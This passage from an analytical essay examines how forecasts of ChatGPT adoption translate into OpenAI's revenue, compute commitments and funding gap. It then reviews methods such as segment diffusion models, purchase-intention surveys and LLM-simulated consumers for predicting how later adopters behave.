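| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 100 million | 200 million | 300 million | +200% |
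| Paying users | 10 million | 4 million | 14 million | +40% |
| Subscription revenue a month | $200 million | $32 million | $232 million | +16% |
| Messages a day | 2 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | +50% |

A forecaster who correctly predicted 300 million users but assumed they would all behave like Group A would expect $600 million in revenue a month and six billion messages a day. The revenue forecast would be 2.6 times the actual figure, and the message forecast would be twice the actual figure.

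The company could close the gap with advertising. To raise revenue by 50 percent, in line with messages, it would need another $68 million a month. That is 34 cents from each person in Group B, or 24 cents from each of the 286 million people in both groups who don't pay. To triple revenue, in line with users, it would need $1.29 a month from each of those 286 million people.

Compute may not rise in line with messages either. If Group B mostly made images, and an image took ten times as much compute as a text answer, B's billion messages would need as much compute as ten billion text answers. Total compute would then rise sixfold while users tripled.

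The company also has some control over compute per message, because it can answer simple questions with a small model. *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists the prices OpenAI charges developers. GPT-6.1 Sol, a capable model, costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, a small one. A difference that large suggests the choice of model can affect spending on compute as much as the number of messages does, although prices aren't the same as costs.

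### Who pays, and how much

As ChatGPT spread, the share of its users who pay dropped to 4 percent in April 2025 and then recovered. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, put the share at roughly 5 percent in July 2025, or about 35 million people. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reported more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, about 8 percent of the 1.2 billion weekly users.

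The December figure includes business subscriptions, but the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February covered only consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* puts paying business users at nine million in the spring. Together with the 50 million consumers, they made up about 6.6 percent of the 900 million weekly users at the time, so the paying share rose by nearly two percentage points in nine months.

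Some of the new subscribers probably pay much less than the earlier ones. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month. Go, a cheaper plan that OpenAI first sold in India and extended worldwide in January 2026, costs $8 in the United States and has local prices elsewhere. If all of the roughly 41 million subscribers added since February were on Go at the American price, they would bring in about $3.9 billion a year. If they were all on Plus, they would bring in $9.8 billion. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers are on each plan.

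At the other end, Pro plans cost $100 to $500 a month. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in the spring, more than 40 percent of it from businesses. That leaves at most $15 billion from 50 million consumer subscribers, or $25 a month each. With many people on cheaper plans, the average can only be that far above the Plus price if a small group pays several times as much. A forecaster would need to know how many later users will join that group, which the total number of users would not show.

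OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026. Its annualized advertising revenue was $100 million within six weeks and $1 billion in August. By December it was $3 billion, according to 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean article relaying the Wall Street Journal. That is about 23 cents a month for each weekly user who doesn't pay. In the example, the same rate would bring in $65 million a month, which is almost enough for revenue to grow as fast as messages but less than a fifth of what it would take to triple revenue.

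OpenAI is planning for much more. It aims for $100 billion of advertising revenue in 2030, according to The Next Web, and Reuters reported in 2025 that it expected 2.6 billion weekly users by then, 8.5 percent of them paying. These figures imply about $42 a year from each non-paying user, compared with less than $3 now. Most people who can pay for a chatbot or attract high advertising prices are probably in rich countries, but ChatGPT's user numbers are growing fastest in Africa and Asia. Revenue per non-paying user could still rise quickly, because the advertising business is less than a year old and has so far reached only some countries.

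Free users also cost money to serve. Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on answering requests in 2025, when ChatGPT had perhaps 600 million weekly users on average. That is about $14 per user a year. An ordinary free user costs less, because the total includes developers and heavy subscribers. So far, advertising covers the cost of serving free users only if they cost less than a fifth of that average.

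### Where the revenue growth comes from

OpenAI usually reports annualised revenue, which scales the revenue of a recent period up to a full year. Around the end of September 2026, news reports put it at nearly $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that this figure included everything customers paid to partners who resell OpenAI's models. Anthropic counts its revenue the same way. With only OpenAI's share of those payments included, the figure was $50 billion.

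During 2026, revenue and user numbers rose at different times.

| 2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users | Annualised revenue | Revenue per weekly user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February to April | 900 million | $25 billion | $28 a year |
| End of September | About 1 billion | $50 billion | $50 a year |
| End of November | 1.2 billion | $50 billion | $42 a year |

Revenue doubled while the number of users rose by about a tenth, then stayed the same while users rose by a fifth in roughly two months. The revenue includes sales to developers and companies that may never open ChatGPT, so the last column does not show what an average user pays.

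Business customers account for most of OpenAI's revenue growth. *OpenAI披露年化收入僅500億美元 低於早前預期*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, reports that annualised revenue grew by 77 percent in the third quarter and business revenue by 107 percent. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers' share of total revenue passed half that quarter, mainly because of coding tools and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. If that share was 50 to 55 percent at the end of September, business customers accounted for about 60 to 65 percent of the growth.

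Consumer revenue grew too, by roughly half on the same assumptions. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in those three months than in all of 2025. But weekly users were growing by only about 4 percent a quarter, so most of the extra money must have come from existing users who started paying, moved to a more expensive plan or saw advertisements.

A forecast of new users would have missed nearly all of this growth. OpenAI's coding and work products had 20 million weekly users in August, about 2 percent of ChatGPT's total. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn similar amounts from very different numbers of users. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* reports that the ChatGPT app had a billion monthly users in May and Claude had 56 million in the second quarter. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion in April, against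 OpenAI's $25 billion, though counting partner sales the same way might put OpenAI slightly ahead.

The Wall Street Journal attributed the flat revenue since September partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Another possible cause is that new users tend to start on the free version, so revenue from them may come later.

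In December, OpenAI stopped treating weekly users as its most important measure. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to focus on revenue because user counts "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

### From users to a funding gap

In November 2025 the bank HSBC forecast OpenAI's user growth and how much money the company would need to raise. According to the technology news site Techzine, HSBC expected OpenAI to grow from about 800 million users to three billion by 2030, and the share who pay to rise from 5 to 10 percent. Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*, adds that this would bring in more than $213 billion of revenue in 2030, some of it from advertising. HSBC also expected compute to cost $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030, and concluded that OpenAI would be $207 billion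 short.

Techzine treats $282 billion as cash that OpenAI will have left after its costs, while Lichtenberg reports that the cumulative cash flow is negative. The arithmetic supports Lichtenberg. A deficit of $282 billion, less $67.5 billion from investments, credit and cash in hand, leaves a gap of about $215 billion, which is close to the one HSBC reported. A surplus of $282 billion set against the compute bill would leave a gap more than twice as large as HSBC's.

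HSBC also estimated, as rules of thumb, that another 500 million users would add about $36 billion of revenue and that raising the paying share from 10 to 20 percent would add $194 billion. These are presumably totals for the whole period, since revenue from all sources in 2030 is only $213 billion. The table uses these estimates to change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Funding gap to 2030 |
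| --- | --- |
| HSBC's forecast: 3 billion users, 10% paying, $792 billion of compute | $207 billion |
| 2.5 billion users | $243 billion |
| 3.5 billion users | $171 billion |
| 3.5 billion users, but only 2% of the extra ones pay | About $197 billion |
| 5% paying | $304 billion |
| 20% paying | $13 billion |
| $750 billion of compute | $165 billion |
| $600 billion of compute | $15 billion |

The number of users matters little. To close the gap by adding users alone, OpenAI would need another 2.9 billion, for a total of 5.9 billion. That is most of the people outside China, including children. Raising the share of users who pay by one percentage point is worth as much as adding 270 million users.

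HSBC also seems to have assumed that additional users would be as likely to pay as everyone else. If 10 percent of 500 million extra users paid, that would add 50 million subscribers. HSBC's figure for the higher paying share implies that these subscribers would bring in about $32 billion of the $36 billion. If the extra users paid at Group B's rate of 2 percent, all 500 million would add only about $10 billion. None of these figures includes the cost of answering the extra users' messages.

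The price assumption also looks optimistic. Depending on how quickly the paying share rises, the extra subscribers in the 20 percent case would have to pay about $17 to $28 a month, which is close to the price of Plus. At Go's $8, they would bring in $55 billion to $90 billion instead of $194 billion, and more than half of the gap would remain.

Since then, the paying share has risen faster than HSBC's forecast required, even allowing for the business accounts in OpenAI's count. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, after earlier commitments of more than $1.4 trillion. Lichtenberg's report indicates that the $1.4 trillion ran to 2033, so the fairer comparison is HSBC's $792 billion, which covers spending to 2030, as the new plan does, and gives a cut of about a quarter. By December, the Journal put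 the commitments to the end of the decade at about $750 billion, so most of that cut had been reversed.

Sacra reports that in September OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, almost the same as HSBC's projection of $282 billion. OpenAI expects about $280 billion of revenue in 2030, more than HSBC did, so it must also expect higher costs. It had about $130 billion in cash at the end of September and expects to use $45 billion this year. On those figures, it still has to raise roughly $100 billion, or somewhat more.

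### Missed targets and fixed commitments

OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, as well as its user target. In April, The Wall Street Journal attributed the misses to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, and reported that the subscriber cancellation rate was a concern, according to The Decoder and Bloomberg Law. OpenAI's cancellation rate is not public, but a company with 50 million subscribers that loses 5 percent of them a month has to add 2.5 million new ones every month to keep its total from falling.

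Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was reportedly worried about future computing contracts, as were directors, who had questioned Sam Altman's strategy of securing ever more compute. OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said that its consumer and business sales were strong. The Next Web pointed out that this response did not contradict the claim that the company had missed its targets.

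Despite the misses, OpenAI is on course to beat its 2026 revenue target, which The Decoder gave as $30 billion. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and about $10 billion in the third. If revenue stays at the November rate, the fourth quarter will add about $12.5 billion, for a total of nearly $35 billion, about a sixth above the target. Most of the excess would come from business customers. But OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion in cash over the year, up from the $25 billion it had expected, so Friar's concern about paying for compute still applies even though revenue has recovered.

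OpenAI had also raised its internal targets. Its annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November was about 20 percent below its plan for the quarter. OpenAI replied that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly.

OpenAI's costs are much more fixed than its income. It has agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, $138 billion from Amazon and about $300 billion from Oracle, according to Sacra. The Oracle contract begins in 2027 and runs for about five years, and most of the Amazon spending is spread over eight years. Subscribers, by contrast, can cancel within a month. Brockman told staff in December that most projects should aim for results in about six months, because two years is "an eternity in AI".

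Suppliers that rent computing capacity to OpenAI share the risk. After the April report, shares in Oracle fell 7.7 percent in a day, and shares in CoreWeave fell 7.4 percent.

### Too little capacity or too much

A company that builds too little computing capacity has to ration its product. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within two days, Altman wrote that the company's chips were "melting" under the load. OpenAI limited how many images people could make and delayed the feature for free users. In the first week, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images, about five each.

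A forecast of users would not have prevented this shortage, because many of these people already used ChatGPT and suddenly wanted something that took far more compute. The shortage seems to have done little lasting damage, since ChatGPT kept gaining users quickly for the rest of the year. Rationing could do more damage in 2026, when frustrated users have good alternatives, and the limits would probably fall first on free users, who include most of the later adopters.

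Building too much can cost far more. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable across the United States, partly because people in the industry kept saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. At that rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years, compared with about 2,000-fold at the rate the industry claimed. Engineers had also learned to send many more signals through each strand. Most of the new fibre lay unused for years, the price of capacity collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, although WorldCom had also committed accounting fraud.

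Fibre laid in 2000 still worked when online video arrived, and companies that bought it cheaply did well out of it. AI chips age much faster. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, and newer chips can make old ones uneconomic before that. If demand arrives two years later than forecast, fibre that lasts 25 years loses 8 percent of its working life, while a chip that lasts five years loses 40 percent, including the years when it was most competitive. A forecast that is right about the eventual level of adoption can therefore still lead to ruinous losses if its timing is wrong.

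How much compute a company should build depends on how much it would lose by building too little or too much. Suppose every dollar of sales needs 67 cents of compute, which fits the 33 percent gross margin that Sacra reports for OpenAI. The company then loses 33 cents of profit on each dollar of demand it can't serve, and 67 cents on the compute for each dollar of sales that never come. To make the most profit on average, it should build only enough compute to have about a one-in-three chance, by its own forecast, of meeting all demand.

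Two things could justify building more. If disappointed customers leave for a rival, so that each dollar of unserved demand eventually costs a dollar of profit, the company should build enough to meet demand in 60 percent of outcomes. If it can recover 80 percent of the cost of spare capacity by using it for something else, it should build enough for about 71 percent, even if no customers leave.

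Long contracts have the opposite effect, because the company must keep paying after it learns that the forecast was wrong. HSBC suggested that OpenAI might have to negotiate an early exit from some leases, and argued that "less capacity is always better than a liquidity crisis". That may be possible, because only a third of the capacity in HSBC's forecast was due to be ready by 2030, and a data centre is easier to cancel before it is built.

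An AI company can sell spare capacity to businesses or use it to train models, which are better options than the fibre companies had. If the 200 million people in Group B never came, the company could offer the compute for their billion daily messages to programmers, who would probably pay more for it. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Brockman telling staff that the more efficiently OpenAI uses compute, the more of it can go to work that earns money. Training earns nothing until someone pays for the resulting model, so it only postpones the need for customers.

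Moving computing capacity between uses will also become harder if hardware becomes more specialised. OpenAI plans to make significant use of its own chip, Jalapeño, from 2027, and designed it to run models rather than train them.

Businesses can make up for weak consumer demand only if their own demand doesn't weaken too. In the third quarter of 2026 their demand would have held up, since business revenue was growing much faster than the number of ChatGPT users. But over the next two months, according to 박, neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected.

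## How can a forecaster allow for users unlike the first ones?

A company that signs compute contracts years ahead has to estimate what later adopters will do before it has data on many of them. Early sales can't provide that estimate, so the forecaster has to study other groups, such as those further along in adoption or people who have not adopted yet. Several methods do this, and some are much better supported than others.

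### A separate curve for each group

A segment model gives each group its own ceiling, start date, p and q, then adds up the curves. With this model, the company in the earlier two-segment example would not have mistaken Segment A for the whole market. The model needs adoption counts for each group and, ideally, an estimate of each group's ceiling from a source other than the sales data.

In their review of pre-launch forecasting, Goodwin and colleagues describe a new drug with two markets. Patients with severe health problems had been waiting for it, while patients with mild symptoms probably began to want it only after the launch. A forecaster who fitted a single curve to the first year would count the backlog of severe cases as ordinary growth.

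The groups that adopt late matter most but have the least data. Hierarchical Bayes methods use data from groups with longer records to inform the estimates for groups with shorter ones. Lenk and Rao (1990) applied this idea to whole products in *New Models from Old*. Before launch, they forecast a new product's sales entirely from the sales histories of earlier products, then update the forecast as the new product's own sales data arrive. The first layer of their method describes how much the Bass model's parameters vary from product to product, and the second describes how unsure the forecaster is about that variation. A forecaster can apply the same method to countries or age groups.

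Suppose a service has nearly finished spreading in several countries, where its ceilings average 60 percent of adults and typically vary by 10 points. In a country where it launched a year ago, sign-ups suggest a ceiling of 30 percent, give or take 20 points. The method weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its uncertainty, so the other countries' average gets four times the weight of the local figure. The combined estimate is 54 percent. A year later, the local data suggest 35 percent, give or take 5 points. The local figure now has four times the weight, and the estimate drops to 40 percent.

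The amount of borrowing depends on how alike the other countries are. If their ceilings had varied by 30 points instead of 10, the first estimate would have been about 39 percent. (A full model also estimates the average and the spread from the data, which this example takes as known.)

Borrowing from other groups makes estimates for new groups more stable. It also tends to raise estimated ceilings that are too low only because the data stop early. But if the new country's true ceiling is 30 percent, the first forecast of 54 percent is worse than one that ignored the other countries. Borrowing helps if the new group resembles the others about as much as they resemble one another. A forecaster who suspects the new group is less similar should assume a wider spread across groups.

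The evidence on accuracy is limited. Before launch, the forecast is roughly an average over earlier products, and such averages were off by about half in the test on consumer electronics. *A Bayesian model for prelaunch sales forecasting of recorded music* (Lee, Boatwright and Kamakura, 2003) used earlier albums to forecast new ones, in a market with several hundred releases a month. Goodwin and colleagues object that the earlier albums' sales covered the same dates as the sales to be forecast, so the model used information a real forecaster would not have had.

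Segment models also require more estimates. Five groups, each with a ceiling, a start date, a p and a q, need 20 values, while a single Bass curve needs three. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that extra parameters made the estimates drift more as data arrived. The extra values do less harm if the forecaster takes them from other sources, such as the number of people in each group who can get the product, instead of estimating them from a short sales record.

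### Asking people who do not use the product

The most direct way to learn about people who haven't adopted a product is to ask them. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, describes the usual question, in which people rate how likely they are to buy a product within a stated period, from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". She cites a 1989 study in which 70 to 90 percent of market research suppliers' clients said they regularly used such questions.

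Forecasters discount the answers because more people say they will buy than do. Goodwin and colleagues give an example that counts each person who chooses the top answer as 0.96 of a purchase and each person who chooses the second as 0.36. If 5 people in 100 choose the top answer and 20 choose the second, the forecast for these two groups is 12 buyers instead of 25. The weights come from similar products launched earlier, for which the forecaster knows what people said and what they did.

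*Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) compared American households' intentions with their purchases in the late 1980s for cars, which were familiar, and personal computers, which were still fairly new.

| Product and period | Said they would buy | Bought | Bought ÷ said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, within a year | 9.5% | 5.1% | 54% |
| Computer, within 6 months | 7.4% | 6.4% | 87% |
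| Computer, in months 7 to 12 | 15.3% | 5.7% | 37% |
| Computer, within a year | 22.6% | 12.1% | 53% |

(Sun and Morwitz describe 15.3 and 5.7 percent as whole-year figures in their text, but their data table gives them for the second half only.) The answers about the next six months were nearly right in total, but those about the six months after that were much too high.

The size of the discount was fairly stable. In a survey of other households a year earlier, purchases of computers came to 57 percent of stated intentions. Applying that ratio to the later survey gives a forecast that 12.9 percent of households would buy, and 12.1 percent did. The same calculation for cars gives 4.8 percent, against an actual 5.1 percent. Both forecasts are about 6 percent off, which is far better than most forecasts of new products. But they cover only one year ahead, and they require data on how the same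 product did the year before. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz, 2000), which did not cover new products, likewise found that intentions predicted sales better than extending past trends did, and that combining several intention-based methods cut the error by about a third.

A discount on people's stated intentions that suits a familiar product is likely to be too small for an unfamiliar one. Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, scored entertainment and communication products for newness, meaning roughly how unsure people were of the benefits and how much they would have to change their habits. In 2004, 620 people reported a total of 1,738 intentions to acquire one of these products within six months. When asked four months later, they had followed through on roughly a third of their intentions for the least new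 product, plasma televisions, and about a sixth for the newest, blogging services. A forecaster who applied the television discount to blogging services would have expected about twice as many new bloggers as there were.

The gap also widened with time. Among people who had not yet bought, the chance of buying in a given month rose for the familiar products and, if anything, fell for the newest. The pattern is clear in the individual answers, but in comparisons between products, newness reliably reduced follow-through only after Alexander adjusted for price and existing ownership.

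Streaming television and phones for texting were also among the newest products in the study. Few people intended to get them within six months, yet both later became everyday products. A survey of intentions may therefore forecast next year's buyers well but reveal almost nothing about how many people will eventually adopt the product. People who can't picture a product may not see why they would want it, and many wait to hear how others get on with it. Others overstate their interest because owning new technology makes them look good. Sun and Morwitz found more overstatement for computers than for cars, and more among people with less education.

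Better survey questions help somewhat. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, recommend asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which students estimated how likely they were to have bought a phone with GPS by each of several future dates. The forecasts were accurate after a hierarchical Bayes model smoothed the answers, but the test had only eight data points, which weren't independent.

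The right discount also depends on the launch. Infosino (1986), in *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings*, found that sales of a new product depended significantly on how the company promoted and distributed it, as well as on how likely people had said they were to buy it. Asking people about their plans also changes what they do. A MarketingProfs summary of research on groceries, cars and computers reports that the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58 percent greater among people who had been surveyed than among similar people who had not. A forecaster who sets the discount by checking what the same respondents bought will therefore trust intentions too much.

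If the non-users whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed did as they planned, about 60 percent of American adults would use chatbots. Discounting those plans at the ratio for cars and computers lowers the figure to about 55 percent. The right discount may be smaller, because a free chatbot is much easier to start using than a computer.

### Revising the forecast as data arrive

A forecaster can also start with a rough forecast and revise it often. Intel, the chip maker, has reported concrete gains from doing this. Its chips take months to make and sell for only a few quarters, so it has to commit to production while demand is still unclear. In *Improving New-Product Forecasting at Intel Corporation*, Wu, Kempf and colleagues (2010) extended the Bass model by combining the forecasts of several diffusion models, then revising the result with leading indicators, measures that tend to change before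 demand does.

In a test on a third of Intel's microprocessor products, the method cut forecasting errors by 33 percent and forecasting time from three days to two hours, compared with the company's existing method. The estimated savings were $11.8 million over four months.

Some of the researchers worked at Intel, and the importance of a 33 percent cut depends on how good the old method was. Intel could also learn from a long line of earlier chips, which few companies with a truly new product can do. The result does not show that revising a forecast accounts for a new kind of customer in time.

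Combining models also has a limit, because averaging doesn't remove errors the models share. If two forecasts are each typically off by 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 14 percent. But models fitted to the same early buyers have the same error about everyone else.

Revising a forecast also helps only to the extent that the company can still change its decisions. A chip maker can alter next quarter's production, but a company that has signed a five-year contract for compute mainly learns how far the contract is from what it needs.

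### Signs to watch among the newest users

Forecasters can spot later adopters sooner in some records than in total adoption. Support for using these records comes more from reasoning and single examples than from tests of accuracy, but most companies already have the data.

A forecaster should check retention first. Suppose a service gains a million users a month, and 60 percent are still active after three months. A promotion then doubles sign-ups to two million a month, but only 30 percent stay that long. Each month's sign-ups still leave 600,000 active users after three months, half as many as a forecaster would expect from extending the sign-up curve. The forecaster should compare groups the same number of months after sign-up, such as in their third month. If earlier users also became less active at the same time, the cause is probably the season or a change in the product. If only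 the newcomers are less active, they probably differ from the earlier users. The forecaster should compare messages per user in the same way.

Sudden changes in price or access are the closest thing to an experiment on later users. When MTN brought cheap handsets to Uganda, one year's sales gave better evidence about poorer customers than Celtel's whole record. The forecaster needs counts from before and after the change, and ideally from a similar place where nothing changed. But companies usually start in the most promising places, so later places will probably respond less, as they did with Opower's energy reports.

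New uses are hard to spot in customer feedback. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) point out that early reviewers and later buyers want different things, and that support requests mostly concern failures. They think emerging uses and people who quietly never adopt are the least likely to surface. Language models can now sort huge volumes of customer comments, but a summary ranked by frequency will hide whatever is still rare.

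Looking only at newcomers helps a forecaster see how later users differ from the first ones. If a service has 100 million users and 150,000 of last month's three million newcomers came for one new purpose, those 150,000 are 0.15 percent of all users but 5 percent of the newcomers. People who never sign up don't appear in either figure, so the company still has to survey them.

### Simulated consumers

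Some firms now prompt a language model to answer as a consumer with a given age, income or history. This seems a cheap substitute for interviewing people who haven't adopted a product, but De Freitas and colleagues argue that such simulations cannot yet reproduce how people adopt truly new products.

Models that simulate people estimate the average person's preferences better than the differences between groups. In a 2026 study that De Freitas and colleagues cite, the differences between simulated groups made little sense, and training the model further on survey answers from each group made the groups more alike. A forecaster would therefore learn little from such a model about how later adopters, such as retired people, differ from early ones, such as programmers.

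Simulated answers about price can also be wrong. When researchers varied the price of groceries in prompts to GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulated demand stayed flat or rose as the price increased, while real people's demand fell. When the price was high, the model answered as if the setting were more expensive. Telling GPT-4 and later models that an experimenter was varying the price, and over what range, made their answers more accurate.

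A more ambitious approach is to build "digital twins" of real people from their earlier answers and personality tests. In one project, the twins made rational choices far more often than the people they copied. For example, they didn't stick with something because they had already paid for it. Real people do, which slows the adoption of new products, so a forecast based on these twins would probably overestimate the speed of adoption.

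De Freitas and colleagues add that a model trained on text can't reveal a wish that nobody has put into words, such as the wish for a touchscreen phone before 2007. Surveys have the same weakness, because respondents couldn't have put the wish into words either. To find such wishes, De Freitas and colleagues suggest watching people struggle with existing products.

Other evidence supports simulation. For existing products, simulated answers often gave roughly the right average willingness to pay, at a fraction of the cost of a survey. For a new feature in a familiar category, such as a projector built into a laptop, training the model on earlier surveys of that category removed much of the error, but did not help in other categories. Another 2026 study found that adding simulated answers to a smaller human survey could reduce both error and cost, but replacing people altogether could make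 the bias worse.

Some of these failures may fade as models improve, and results from GPT-4 and a single set of twins are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But most of these tests compare simulated answers with people's answers, while a forecaster needs to know whether simulated answers predict what people later do. People's own answers are least reliable for the newest products.

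### When a range beats a finer model

A more detailed model can shift uncertainty to its inputs without reducing it. If the ceiling depends on price, for instance, the forecaster has to predict the price first. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 2001 review which suggested that this is why forecasts don't become more accurate when the ceiling varies with the factors that affect it. They also expect realistic margins of error for new products to be so wide that managers may dismiss them as uninformative.

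Scenarios are more useful when the outcomes fall into separate cases. Suppose early records fit both a market of 30 million users, in which a second group never starts using the product, and one of 80 million, in which it does. The average, 55 million, will be wrong either way. Suppose also that capacity for a million users costs $10 million and brings in $15 million if people use it.

| Plan | Profit if 30 million come | Profit if 80 million come |
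| --- | --- | --- |
| Build for the average, 55 million | −$100 million | $275 million |
| Build for 30 million and pay $25 million for the right to add 50 million later | $125 million | $375 million |

The second plan is better in both cases, so the company doesn't have to know how likely each one is. This holds as long as the right to expand costs less than $125 million. If suppliers won't sell that right, or new capacity takes too long to build, the company has to consider how likely each case is.

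Each scenario needs a sign that distinguishes it from the others and a date for checking that sign. Without such a sign, managers will tend to treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Here, as in the two-segment example, the sign is whether people in the second group keep using the product.

A weakness of scenario planning is that it's hard to score. Goodwin and colleagues recommend research on it as a preparation for forecasting, but they don't offer evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate. A company like Intel, which has many similar past products and a decision to make every quarter, gains more from improving its forecasting model than from scenario planning. Scenarios suit a company that is making one large commitment years ahead and has data on hardly anyone from the group that will decide the outcome.
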